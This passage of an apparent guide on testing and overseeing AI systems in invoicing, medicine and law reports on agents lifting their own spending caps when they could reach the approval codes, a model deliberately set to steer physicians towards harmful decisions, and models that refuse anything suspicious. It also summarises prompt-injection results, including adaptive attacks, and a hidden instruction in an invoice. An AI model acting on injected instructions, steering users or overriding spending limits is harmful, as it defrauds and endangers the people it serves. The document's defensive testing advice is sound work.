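An attack that is implausible in routine clinical work may still happen. Doctors have no reason to deceive their hospital's software, but someone seeking opioids might, and deception is an ordinary risk in invoices and lawsuits. Chang and colleagues want systems tested on both realistic and hostile cases. Companies should report the two results separately, because a system that scores 95 per cent overall on 900 realistic cases and 100 hostile ones may have failed half of the hostile ones.

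The best realistic test cases come from an organisation's own mistakes, such as a duplicate invoice, an expired contract or a doctor's wrong first guess. Lopez and colleagues showed that a wrong first guess can steer a model. Testers can then vary the order, wording and urgency of the same facts. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* warns that such changes may shift a medical recommendation. Some cases should also run over several messages, because a real diagnosis develops as new results arrive, and nearly all the studies that Chang and colleagues reviewed used a single question.

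### Count the genuine cases that the system refuses

A system could pass a test made up only of attacks by refusing everything, so the test must also include genuine cases. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained to resist attacks can learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious, which ends the user's task as well as the attack. Some of the genuine cases should therefore look odd, such as a supplier that really has changed banks or a patient who needs an unusually high dose.

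Even a low rate of wrong refusals can cause trouble. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which ten are misleading. Its system stops all ten, but also stops 4 per cent of the genuine ones, or about 400. Only one in 41 of the stopped invoices is misleading, so the staff who review them will probably start approving them without careful checks.

### How many cases are enough

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a system rarely fails. If a system fails in 1 per cent of cases, the chance that it passes 300 independent cases in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A company that sees no failures in 300 such cases can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent. By the statistical rule of three, the upper limit at that confidence level is roughly 3/*n* after *n* cases without a failure. To bring the limit down to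 one in 1,000, the company would need 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure in 300 cases would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The rule works only if the cases are independent. Suppose testers take 30 invoices and run each one ten times with slightly different wording. They have 300 runs, but if the system handles one version correctly it will probably handle the other nine correctly too. A standard correction is

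*effective cases = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per invoice − 1) × correlation),*

where the correlation is 0 if runs of the same invoice are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. At 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 independent cases, and the upper limit is about 5.5 per cent. At 1, they are worth only 30, and the limit is 10 per cent. When no run has failed, the results can't show what the correlation is, so a cautious tester assumes 30. Repeated runs are good for finding out how erratic a system is on one case, but a company that wants a lower limit should collect more invoices.

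#### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Blocking a sender after three failures would reduce this chance to about 6 per cent, though an attacker may be able to return under another address.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In tests of Claude Fable 5.1 as a coding agent with safeguards on, Anthropic reports that 2.05 per cent of attempts succeeded, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in about 39 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 18, because some scenarios were much weaker than others. In those 18, about 4.6 per cent of attempts succeeded. A company doesn't know in advance whether its process resembles the weak scenarios or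 the strong ones, so it should test its own system with repeated attempts.

### Why fixed tests overstate safety

Many security tests replay a fixed collection of attacks. Developers learn to block these, while real attackers invent new ones. CAISI tested a Claude model from October 2024 this way, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Working with British government testers, CAISI then developed attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on other tasks. The success rate rose to 81 per cent.

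*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that looked strong against fixed attacks failed up to 50 per cent of the time against an attacker who revised each attempt. The researchers chose the 40 test cases because they were vulnerable, so this figure is not an average for everyday use.

On a fixed external test, only 0.1 per cent of single attempts to mislead Fable 5.1 succeeded, rising to 1.0 per cent when the attacker had 15 tries. But without the extra safeguards, an attacker trained on a set of 40 coding scenarios succeeded at least once in 31 of them. Anthropic points out that this attacker had practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, which real attackers rarely have. That is a reasonable point about a system built inside one company, but it is less reassuring for a product that a criminal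 can buy and practise on.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, scoring too well for the tests to reveal much. A company should still keep a fixed set of tests to compare successive versions of its system, but before a major release it also needs new attacks from its own staff or a specialist firm.

#### More attacks are not always better

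Even if a supplier has tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks, most of them may be the same trick reworded, so a buyer should ask how many different techniques the supplier tested. Zorz describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to attack a small model, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool supplied 7,132 of these and the other 4,282. The test was small, but the model trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks in three of the four set-ups. At worst, it failed in 19 of 40 cases, compared with 11 for the other model.

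It also helps to know which model the attacks were designed for. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat a resistant model were particularly likely to beat weaker ones too, but the reverse did not hold. A collection of attacks built against a weak model is therefore a poor test of a more resistant one.

A test in which every attack fails may be no evidence that the system is safe. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for making agents more resistant, tried an automated attacker against several defended models. In most cases the attacker never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from and couldn't improve. The paper rightly doesn't count this as evidence of safety. To avoid mistaking a weak attack for a safe system, testers can first run the attack on an unprotected copy of the system. If it fails there too,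 it is probably too weak to be a useful test.

### Results that should stop a release

Before the test, the company should write down the worst results it will accept, because people who have spent six months on a system will find reasons to excuse a bad result.

| Result | Why it should stop the release | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An external check allows something that its rule forbids | A fixed rule should never fail, so one failure means a fault | Repair the check and repeat the test |
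| Misleading material causes severe, irreversible harm that nothing stops | One success in testing suggests that others are possible | Add a check or reduce the system's authority |
| The upper limit on the error rate is above what the company can tolerate | A low count may be luck | Test more cases or reduce authority |
| The system stops more genuine cases than staff can review | Staff will start approving them unread | Adjust the system and repeat both halves of the test |
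| Nobody can reconstruct a wrong decision from the log | The company couldn't investigate a real one | Repair the log |

Stopping a release doesn't have to mean abandoning the system. One that fails as an approver may still be useful for drafting.

The testers should not report to the manager whose launch depends on the result, and somebody outside that manager's team should have the power to stop the launch. The people who write the system's instructions shouldn't see the final test cases, or they may tune the instructions to fit the cases. People who grade the answers shouldn't know which version of a case they are grading. A supplier's own test needs even more scrutiny, and buyers can ask the supplier to publish its data, as Uchibeke did with most of the data from APort Vault. A small clinic can't separate all these roles, but it can swap test cases with another clinic, and the two can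 grade each other's results.

### What to log

After release, an investigator needs a log to reconstruct what the system read and did. The log should contain both the original document and the text that the model received from it, because words may appear in one and be hidden in or missing from the other. It should also show who supplied each input, which version of the instructions applied, what the system looked up, what action it requested, what each external check decided and whether a person changed the result. The system must not be able to edit the log. Because the log will contain medical records or bank details, few people should have access to it, and the company should delete it when it is no longer needed.

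The log also has to record which model answered, because it may not be the one the company requested. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead, and this happened in about half of the coding runs on the fixed external test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers of the previous version couldn't easily tell which model they were using.

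Settings can also change without anyone noticing. Anthropic's report corrects earlier results that its outside tester had labelled "without thinking", meaning with the model's reasoning mode off. A changed default had switched that mode on. If specialists can make this mistake, an accounts department can too, so the software should record the settings automatically.

### Random audits

In a random audit, someone checks a random sample of completed decisions against the original sources. If one decision in 200 is wrong, a sample of 600 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error, because 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.95. An auditor who misses one error in five would need a sample of 750 to have the same chance of finding one. The auditor should not be the person who approved the decisions, because that person may well repeat the same oversight.

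Spreading an audit over time finds faults sooner. Suppose an update makes the system get one decision in 200 wrong. A company that audits 30 random decisions every working day will probably find an error within about a week, and has a 95 per cent chance of finding one within 20 days. If a company instead audits 600 decisions at the end of each quarter, the same number that the first company audits in 20 days, the fault could run for almost three months before the audit starts.

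Random samples often miss errors that are rare or concentrated in a small group. If only 100 of 10,000 invoices a month come from new suppliers, a sample of 600 will include about six. The company should sample new suppliers' invoices more heavily, perhaps checking half of them, and calculate their error rate separately. If one attack succeeds in 10,000 decisions, a sample of 600 has only a 6 per cent chance of including it.

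### Planted test cases

A company can plant false cases among the real ones to find out whether it would notice a rare attack. For example, a tester emails an invoice from an invented supplier whose bank account belongs to the company. If the system pays it, the company keeps the money and can measure how many days pass before anyone in finance notices. This is the best available estimate of how long a real fraud of the same kind would go unnoticed. At least one senior person outside finance should know about the test, so that nobody reports the invoice to the police as a real fraud.

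Tests in medicine and law need more care. A hospital should plant false information only in the record of an invented patient, and should block every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. A law firm can add an invented precedent to a copy of a closed case, but it must never plant anything in a document that will go to a court. Elliott hid text in such a document, and calling it an audit did not excuse it.

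Planted cases need to vary, because staff will soon learn to recognise a supplier that appears every March. There will usually be few of them, so even if staff find all ten invoices planted in a year, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent. This limit comes from the exact calculation, because the rule of three is too rough for so few cases.

### Retest after every change

A new model can be better on average but worse at one of the company's tasks. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the tools, the text-extraction software or the documents the system can search. Running both cases in each of 200 pairs five times takes 2,000 runs. At ten cents a run, that costs $200, which is little compared with one misdirected payment. Paying people to check the unusual results costs more, so after a minor change the company can have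 them review only the answers that differ from the previous version's.

Suppliers may also change a model without telling their customers. Running 50 test cases automatically every night can reveal a large change, but will usually miss a small one. If the results suddenly get worse, the company can return to the previous version or reduce the system's authority while it investigates, provided it has prepared both options in advance.

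### Report incidents

Employees need a simple way to report that the system may have been misled, even if a check outside the model prevented the loss. A near miss shows that an attack got past the model, and the next one may be small enough to get past the check too. Whoever receives the report should save the original material, stop similar decisions and search the log for other cases involving the same sender or text. They should then tell the company that provides the model and the affected supplier, patient or client.

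The report should state separately whether someone tried to mislead the system, whether the system made a wrong decision, and whether anyone suffered a loss. If it confuses these, an attempt can look like a loss, as in the OECD's entry on the web campaigns that Zscaler found.

The team responsible for the system shouldn't be able to close a report alone, because it might do so too early, as Mindgard believed Doctronic had. Before a report is closed, someone outside the team should rerun the misleading case and its clean version. Both should then be added to the permanent test set.

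## Making human approval a real check

Human approval prevents a loss only if the approver notices the AI system's error. Organisations often answer worries about misled systems by pointing out that a finance manager releases the payment run, a doctor confirms the diagnosis or a lawyer signs the brief. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough, a habit known as automation bias.

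### Doctors with an AI that steered them

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 225 physicians from 42 countries. They came from eight clinical disciplines but all worked in neurocritical care, which treats life-threatening conditions of the brain and nerves. Each made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases and could consult an AI model.

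The physicians did not know that the researchers had given the same model two sets of instructions. It guided them towards the correct option under one set and towards a harmful option under the other. Experts had agreed on the correct and harmful options, and every physician worked under both conditions.

| | With the helpful AI | With the steering AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |
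| Share of decisions that were harmful | 2% | 49% |
| Share of decisions that were correct | 83% | 25% |

The percentages come from 2,485 decisions, about 11 per physician. After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval: 43 to 51), so chance is not a plausible explanation. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage.

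Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the steering AI, 141 reported nothing unusual. The other 49 reported something odd, but some may have noticed it only after deciding. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering. A hospital therefore can't count on its doctors to catch each error or to report that a system has gone wrong.

*Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026) notes that the cases were simulated and that the researchers set the model to steer doctors deliberately, so the 49 per cent does not estimate how often doctors approve an ordinary AI mistake. An AI system that has read a false referral letter will repeat the letter's claim, but it has no harmful goal to pursue through the rest of the conversation, and many models withdraw a claim when a doctor objects. The steering model, by contrast, could keep looking for a better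 argument. A hidden instruction to promote a particular drug would be closer to the experiment, if the hospital's model followed it.

The experiment also compared physicians using a harmful AI with physicians using a helpful one, not with physicians working alone, so part of the fall from 83 to 25 per cent may come from losing the helpful AI's advice. Even so, the result suggests that giving an expert the final say is not a sufficient safeguard.

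Yesil concludes that designers should put strict limits on the model's output before it reaches the clinician, though such limits would not catch a plausible treatment that is wrong for the patient.

### Doctors with an AI that was merely wrong

Ordinary errors can mislead doctors too, even those with training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course covering how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

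*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that 44 physicians took part in the trial and about 70 per cent in each group consulted the AI. Those who received the flawed recommendations scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. They had twelve and a half minutes per case, so haste probably doesn't fully explain the lower scores. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

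A larger experiment is more encouraging. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians who saw a simple AI recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, whereas following the AI every time would have led them to the best treatment in only 31.8 per cent of decisions. Less prescriptive advice led to worse decisions, with physicians choosing the best treatment 42.9 per cent of the time.

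These physicians corrected much of the bad advice but missed the best treatment in more than 40% of decisions. Perhaps a recommendation is easier to reject than a model that argues back in conversation. That is only a guess, because the two experiments used different cases and doctors. But a misled invoice or prescribing system usually resembles the sepsis tool more than the steering model, and a reviewer has a fair chance of correcting it under good conditions.

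### Whether the reviewer should judge first

People who see a suggested answer before forming their own view may stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. A team led from Columbia University tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs each, with help from an AI model that was right about 79 per cent of the time. Some physicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Others saw the AI's diagnosis first, then reconsidered with it hidden.

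*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study version published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, reports that clinicians became "noticeably more likely to defer" when they saw the AI's suggestion first. The preprint gives weaker support. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they got cases right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who read explanations written by a language model, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first, but this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the physicians' characteristics. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

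The measure is also rough. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, since the task was hard and they had only a photograph. The AI was wrong on two or three of each physician's 12 cases. A physician with 11.5 per cent accuracy who ignored the AI would get all of those cases wrong about three times in four, and so would usually count as deferential. The physicians' low initial accuracy also weakens the study's most reassuring result, that wrong suggestions barely reduced their accuracy, because it could not have fallen much further.

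The results for the 623 lay people in the study are clearer. They had the easier task of telling melanoma from harmless moles, and got 69.7 per cent right on their own. An explanation written by a language model raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. Many business reviewers are closer to these lay people than to the doctors. For example, a sales manager may have to approve a contract based on a fluent summary of its liability clauses.

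People who judge a case before seeing an AI's advice can still be misled by it. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the American medical licensing examination, then read an AI model's analysis and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent. But when the AI was wrong, they abandoned 10.3 per cent of the answers they had got right. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they switched to the right answer only 36.4 per cent of the time. No group saw the AI's analysis first, so the experiment can't show how much difference the order made.

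The argument for judging first therefore rests less on these measurements than on the fact that an opinion the reviewer recorded before seeing the AI's answer can't be a copy of it. If the two disagree, the organisation knows that the case needs another look. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a similar suggestion to make users offer a hypothesis before the AI proposes other conditions to consider.

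A doctor who makes a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer can avoid content steering by recording the diagnosis where the model cannot read it. This takes extra time on every case, so it makes sense for a suspected cancer but not for a routine renewal.

### Advice that leans one way

A reviewer can also approve decisions that each look reasonable while the AI pushes them, taken together, in one direction. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a public hospital in Sichuan, China, over a month in summer 2025. The hospital's booking system offered a medical chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with 117 physicians. Another 62 physicians saw only patients without the offer. The researchers randomised 12,498 appointments, of which 11,666 led to a completed visit.

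The chatbot usually attached a warning when it mentioned drugs, and did so in 90.8 per cent of its references to traditional Chinese medicine. But it recommended diagnostic tests without any caution in 94.5 per cent of its references to them. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a harmful drug than over an unnecessary test.

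Patients who were offered the chatbot used it before only 17 per cent of their visits. Still, the offer cut the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 per cent, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent. If the offer affected only the patients who used the chatbot, it cut their prescription rate by about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.17). The changes were largest among physicians who described themselves as open to patients' views.

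Nobody set out to mislead anyone, and the patients may have been better off, because Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe and Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term. The experiment is useful because a qualified physician made every decision, in real care, and the AI's leaning still affected those decisions. It reached the physicians only through patients, who brought the AI's advice to their appointments. As with the drug advertisements, reviewing cases one at a time would probably not reveal the shift. Somebody has to compare totals, such as the share of patients who receive a particular drug before and after the system arrives.

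### What a useful review requires

Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 2 per cent of cases, and a reviewer working alone would miss one such error in ten. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the AI's, errors get through in 0.2 per cent of cases. If seeing the AI's answer makes the reviewer miss half of its errors, that rises to 1 per cent. The reviewer's signature looks the same either way, so the organisation has to arrange the work to keep the reviewer's judgement as independent of the AI's as possible.

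#### The source, and something the source's author doesn't control

The reviewer needs to see the original invoice, clinical note or brief, because the AI's summary will repeat any error the AI made and may leave out the clue that would expose it. In Connecticut, a person noticed the odd white space in Elliott's motion, which no summary would have mentioned. Software can help by opening the original at the passage the AI relied on, as long as the reviewer can also read the rest.

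A false source can mislead the reviewer as well as the AI, so the reviewer also needs independent information, such as a phone call to the supplier on the number already on file or a fresh blood pressure reading. Without such information, a second signature adds little, even from someone senior.

#### Enough time

A person who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has

*8 × 3,600 ÷ 400 = 72 seconds*

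for each, without a break. That is enough to glance at a payee and an amount, but not to read a contract or ring a supplier. If a proper review takes five minutes, one person can do at most 96 a day, and 400 would take more than 33 hours of work. The company must then employ five reviewers, send fewer cases to review or admit that the approval is a formality.

Reviewers also need enough time when the requests arrive. An average of five minutes per case is not enough if 150 of the day's requests come in at 4:30 pm and the payment run closes at 5 pm.

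#### Freedom to refuse

Approving a request often takes one click, while refusing it means writing an explanation and upsetting a colleague who wants the supplier paid. A reviewer in that position will approve doubtful cases. Refusal should take no more effort than approval, and the reviewer should be able to answer "not sure", which sends the case to somebody else. If nobody answers, the payment should stay on hold, because a system that pays automatically after 24 hours could release 400 unchecked payments while a reviewer is off sick.

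Managers also need to be careful with targets, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on cases cleared per hour has a reason not to look closely. A very low refusal rate may mean that the AI is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading, and planted test cases are the best way to find out which.

#### Approval beyond the agent's reach

According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten models lifted their users' spending caps when the agent could reach the approval codes. Human approval must therefore happen where the agent has no access, with credentials that only the approver holds. The approval screen should also take the payee, account and amount from the payment software, not from the agent, because a misled agent can describe the payment wrongly.

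### When review does more harm than good

Many reviews do not meet these conditions, and even good ones cause delay. Some critics say that a doctor's supervision can make a good system worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a JAMA article, suggests that supervision may sometimes lower accuracy, partly because clinicians are not always good judges of when to trust a model. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians say that AI should support doctors' judgement, not replace it.

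Medical Economics reports two of the examples behind the critics' argument. In a 2023 trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. In another study of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Both studies compare AI against doctors, rather than against AI whose decisions a doctor reviews. They therefore show that waiting for a doctor can delay effective treatment, but not that a doctor's review makes good AI decisions worse.

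It is easy to see how it could, though. Review raises accuracy only if

*error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of right decisions spoiled.*

The more accurate an AI system is, the fewer of its correct decisions a human reviewer can overturn before the review lowers accuracy overall. For example, a reviewer might correct half of a system's errors but also overturn 3 per cent of its correct decisions. If the system is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the reviewer gains 10 percentage points and loses 2.4, so accuracy rises from 80 to about 88 per cent. If the system is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the same reviewer gains one point and loses 2.9, so accuracy falls from 98 to about 96 per cent.

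Accuracy is the wrong measure when some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong, and each wrong payment loses £5,000. If the reviewer stops 10 of the wrong payments, that saves £50,000. If the reviewer also holds up 29 genuine payments, each costs perhaps £20 in annoyed suppliers and lost discounts, or about £600 in total. Review is worthwhile here even though it makes the system less accurate. In medicine, a doctor who wrongly overrules the AI may do as much harm as the AI's own error, so the case against review is stronger there.

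#### Reserving review for exceptions

Software should replace the reviewer wherever a fixed rule can decide the matter. For example, a program can compare an account number with the approved list without the mistakes people make when tired. Where errors are small and reversible, a company can also drop individual review and audit a random sample instead. It should keep individual review where the harm is large and irreversible, or where the deciding fact is not in any database.

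| Decision | Who should check it |
|---|---|
| Pay a known supplier a matched invoice within the limits | Software, with random audits |
| Change a supplier's bank account | A person, every time, after phoning the supplier |
| Renew a low-risk drug with recent readings on file | Software, with a clinician for exceptions |
| Diagnose a suspected cancer | A doctor who records a view before seeing the AI's |
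| Confirm that a cited case exists | Software |
| Decide whether the case supports the argument | A lawyer who reads the passage |

A reviewer can catch more errors by checking only the exceptions than by checking everything. Suppose 4 of a day's 400 approvals are wrong, and a reviewer with 72 seconds per case catches one. If the reviewer instead checks only 40 cases picked out by rules, there are 12 minutes for each, and the reviewer might catch 80 per cent of the errors among them. That averages 2.4 errors caught if the 40 cases include three of the four errors, but only 0.8 if they include one, which is worse than checking everything.

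The benefit therefore depends on how well the rules choose cases for review. They should use facts that an outsider can't easily change, such as whether the account is new or the amount is unusual for that supplier. Low confidence from the AI may be a useful extra reason to send a case to a person, but high confidence should never be a reason to skip review, since a model that has accepted a forged letter may still be very confident. Auditors should also sample the 360 unreviewed cases, because the rules will miss some kinds of error, which the reviewer will then never see among the 40.

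## Who bears the loss and what the rules require

Even a good reviewer will sometimes approve a false invoice. Under payment law, who bears the loss depends on whether the customer authorised the payment, which is hard to determine when a misled AI agent sent it. In medicine and law, it depends mainly on which professional was responsible, and AI has had much less effect on the answer.

### A doctored invoice under UK rules

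RUSI imagines a very small business whose AI agent pays everyday bills under £1,000 without asking the owner. A fraudster sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay a different bank account, and the agent follows it. The owner clicks on nothing and never sees the payment. Suppose the invoice is for £950. UK rules offer the owner two ways to recover the money from a bank.

#### The rules on unauthorised payments

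Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, unless it can show fraud or gross negligence. Coyle (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, explains that a payment counts as authorised if the customer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The customer can consent in advance, without approving each payment. The bank will therefore argue that the customer consented when setting up the AI agent.

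The owner can reply that permission to pay suppliers does not cover paying a criminal. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts from wider discretion to choose who gets paid, and finds the rules unclear about which of these a customer grants to an agent. If the owner had agreed with the bank that the agent could pay only verified accounts, the case for a refund would be strong. If that limit existed only in the agent's settings, the bank could answer that it did not know about the limit and received a valid order.

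The regulations fit this case badly because they assume a person uses judgement when approving a payment. Unlike a card thief, this agent had permission to pay, but it used that permission on false grounds. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons sees the main issue as deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave it.

#### Reimbursement for authorised push payment fraud

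In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into making the payment. Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse many victims. The scheme covers consumers, charities and microenterprises, which are broadly businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover of no more than €2 million, so RUSI's business qualifies. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, a split that Freshfields (2026) suggests regulators might copy for payments by agents. *APP scams maximum level of reimbursement* (2024), from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), sets the maximum at £85,000 per claim. The sending bank may deduct up to £100, so the owner would recover at least £850.

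However, the rules define this fraud as manipulating, deceiving or persuading a "consumer", their term for everyone the scheme covers, and here the fraudster deceived software. Read literally, the definition excludes the owner. On a more generous reading, the agent is the owner's tool, so deceiving it is a way of deceiving the owner. That reading seems better, because the scheme is meant to give banks a reason to stop payments to fraudsters, and banks can do that equally well whether the fraudster deceived a person or software. But the owner can't rely on that reading. Pinsent Masons expects regulators will probably have to extend the scheme to cover manipulated agents.

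Banks can also refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent. If a person made the payment, the bank can ask whether they ignored a warning. An AI agent can't be careless in that sense. A sensible test is whether its owner set it up carelessly, for example by letting it pay accounts that nobody had confirmed, but the rules don't yet include this test.

The owner therefore recovers £950, at least £850, or nothing. RUSI fears the last result, because a bank could argue that the first set of rules doesn't apply because the payment was authorised, and that the second doesn't because no human was deceived. A bank would struggle to defend both positions, though. If the agent's decision counts as the owner's consent, it is hard to see why deceiving the agent shouldn't count as deceiving the owner.

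The APP scheme doesn't cover a company with 50 employees, and the company's contract with its bank may exclude some of the other protections. Many of the accounts payable departments that fraudsters target belong to companies in this position.

How much fraud victims recover depends heavily on whether the UK's reimbursement scheme covers their claim. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that victims recovered 97 per cent on claims within the scheme's scope but only 65 per cent overall. The regulator planned a formal consultation on the scheme for December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

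#### Changes under discussion

The government knows that the rules fit agents poorly. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, announced plans that month for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability.

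Banks may now hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect authorised push payment (APP) fraud and need time to contact the customer. This restores some of the delay that an AI agent removes, but only when the bank is suspicious, and a £950 payment to a new account may not look unusual.

### The United States and the European Union

An American business would probably bear the loss. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted for business transfers, generally puts the loss on the customer if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed to. The agent used genuine credentials, so the procedure would have worked as intended.

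American consumers have more protection against unauthorised transfers, but a transfer usually doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave access to whoever made it. CBA, an association of American consumer banks, concluded after a symposium that the existing rules "have an uncertain application to agentic payments". *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, starts from much the same question as Dowden, whether the agent stayed within the authority it was given. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that American law doesn't hold software responsible, so the agent can't bear the loss itself. Digital Transactions finds that if someone hijacks the agent, there is no established way to divide the loss between the customer, the bank and whoever is responsible for the agent.

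The EU is replacing its payment rules. Linklaters' *UK EU fintech and payments regulation update December 2025* (2025) reports a political agreement that would make banks check the payee's name for every credit transfer and bear more fraud losses. HM Treasury still described the agreement as provisional in July 2026. The name check could expose the doctored invoice, because the account wouldn't be in the supplier's name. But an agent might ignore the warning, so a company should make its payment software stop whenever the names don't match. The agreement also extends banks' liability when a fraudster poses as one of their employees, but the fraudster in this case posed as a supplier.

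A separate EU directive on product liability, which member states must implement by December 2026, makes producers of defective software liable without proof of fault. Coyle notes that the directive excludes pure economic loss, such as money lost through a payment error. A patient injured by defective software may therefore have a claim against its producer under the directive, but a business owner who loses money through a payment error does not.

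### What Google's payments protocol records

Many disputes about agents will depend on what the user allowed. Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer recorded the order, the agent's provider recorded the instruction and the payment service recorded the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

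Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to supply that connection. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed records, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers the payment. If the user will be absent, they approve limits in advance on a screen that no language model controls. The agent later fills in the purchase details and signs them with its own key. Ordinary software at the merchant and the payment companies then checks the purchase against the limits, and the companies return signed receipts.

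These records make it hard for anyone to deny later what they approved or received. But the specification doesn't cover how companies should use the records to resolve a dispute, how long they should keep them or how they should retrieve them. It also doesn't cover what happens when one shopping agent passes its authority to another. AP2 doesn't determine who pays, either. According to the AP2 overview, the aim is to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish their own principles of liability.

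The protocol would not necessarily have helped the owner in RUSI's example. It is designed for purchases where a merchant signs a checkout, so it doesn't naturally cover a bank transfer to settle an emailed invoice. Even if the fraudster had signed a checkout, a mandate to pay anyone up to £1,000 would have allowed the purchase, and the bank could then have used the signed record against the owner as proof that they had authorised it. A narrower mandate that named the permitted suppliers would have blocked the payment.

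US Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on 21 July 2026 that would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would not expressly require companies to link their records.

### Contracts and insurance

Where the law is unclear, the contracts between the companies involved matter more. The British law firm Ashfords warns in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) that the AI provider, the wallet, the bank and the merchant may each describe themselves as a limited technical intermediary. The customer can then find that under every contract somebody else is responsible. The firm advises the companies to agree in advance who checks the agent's authority, who watches for suspicious behaviour, who keeps the records and how they will share losses.

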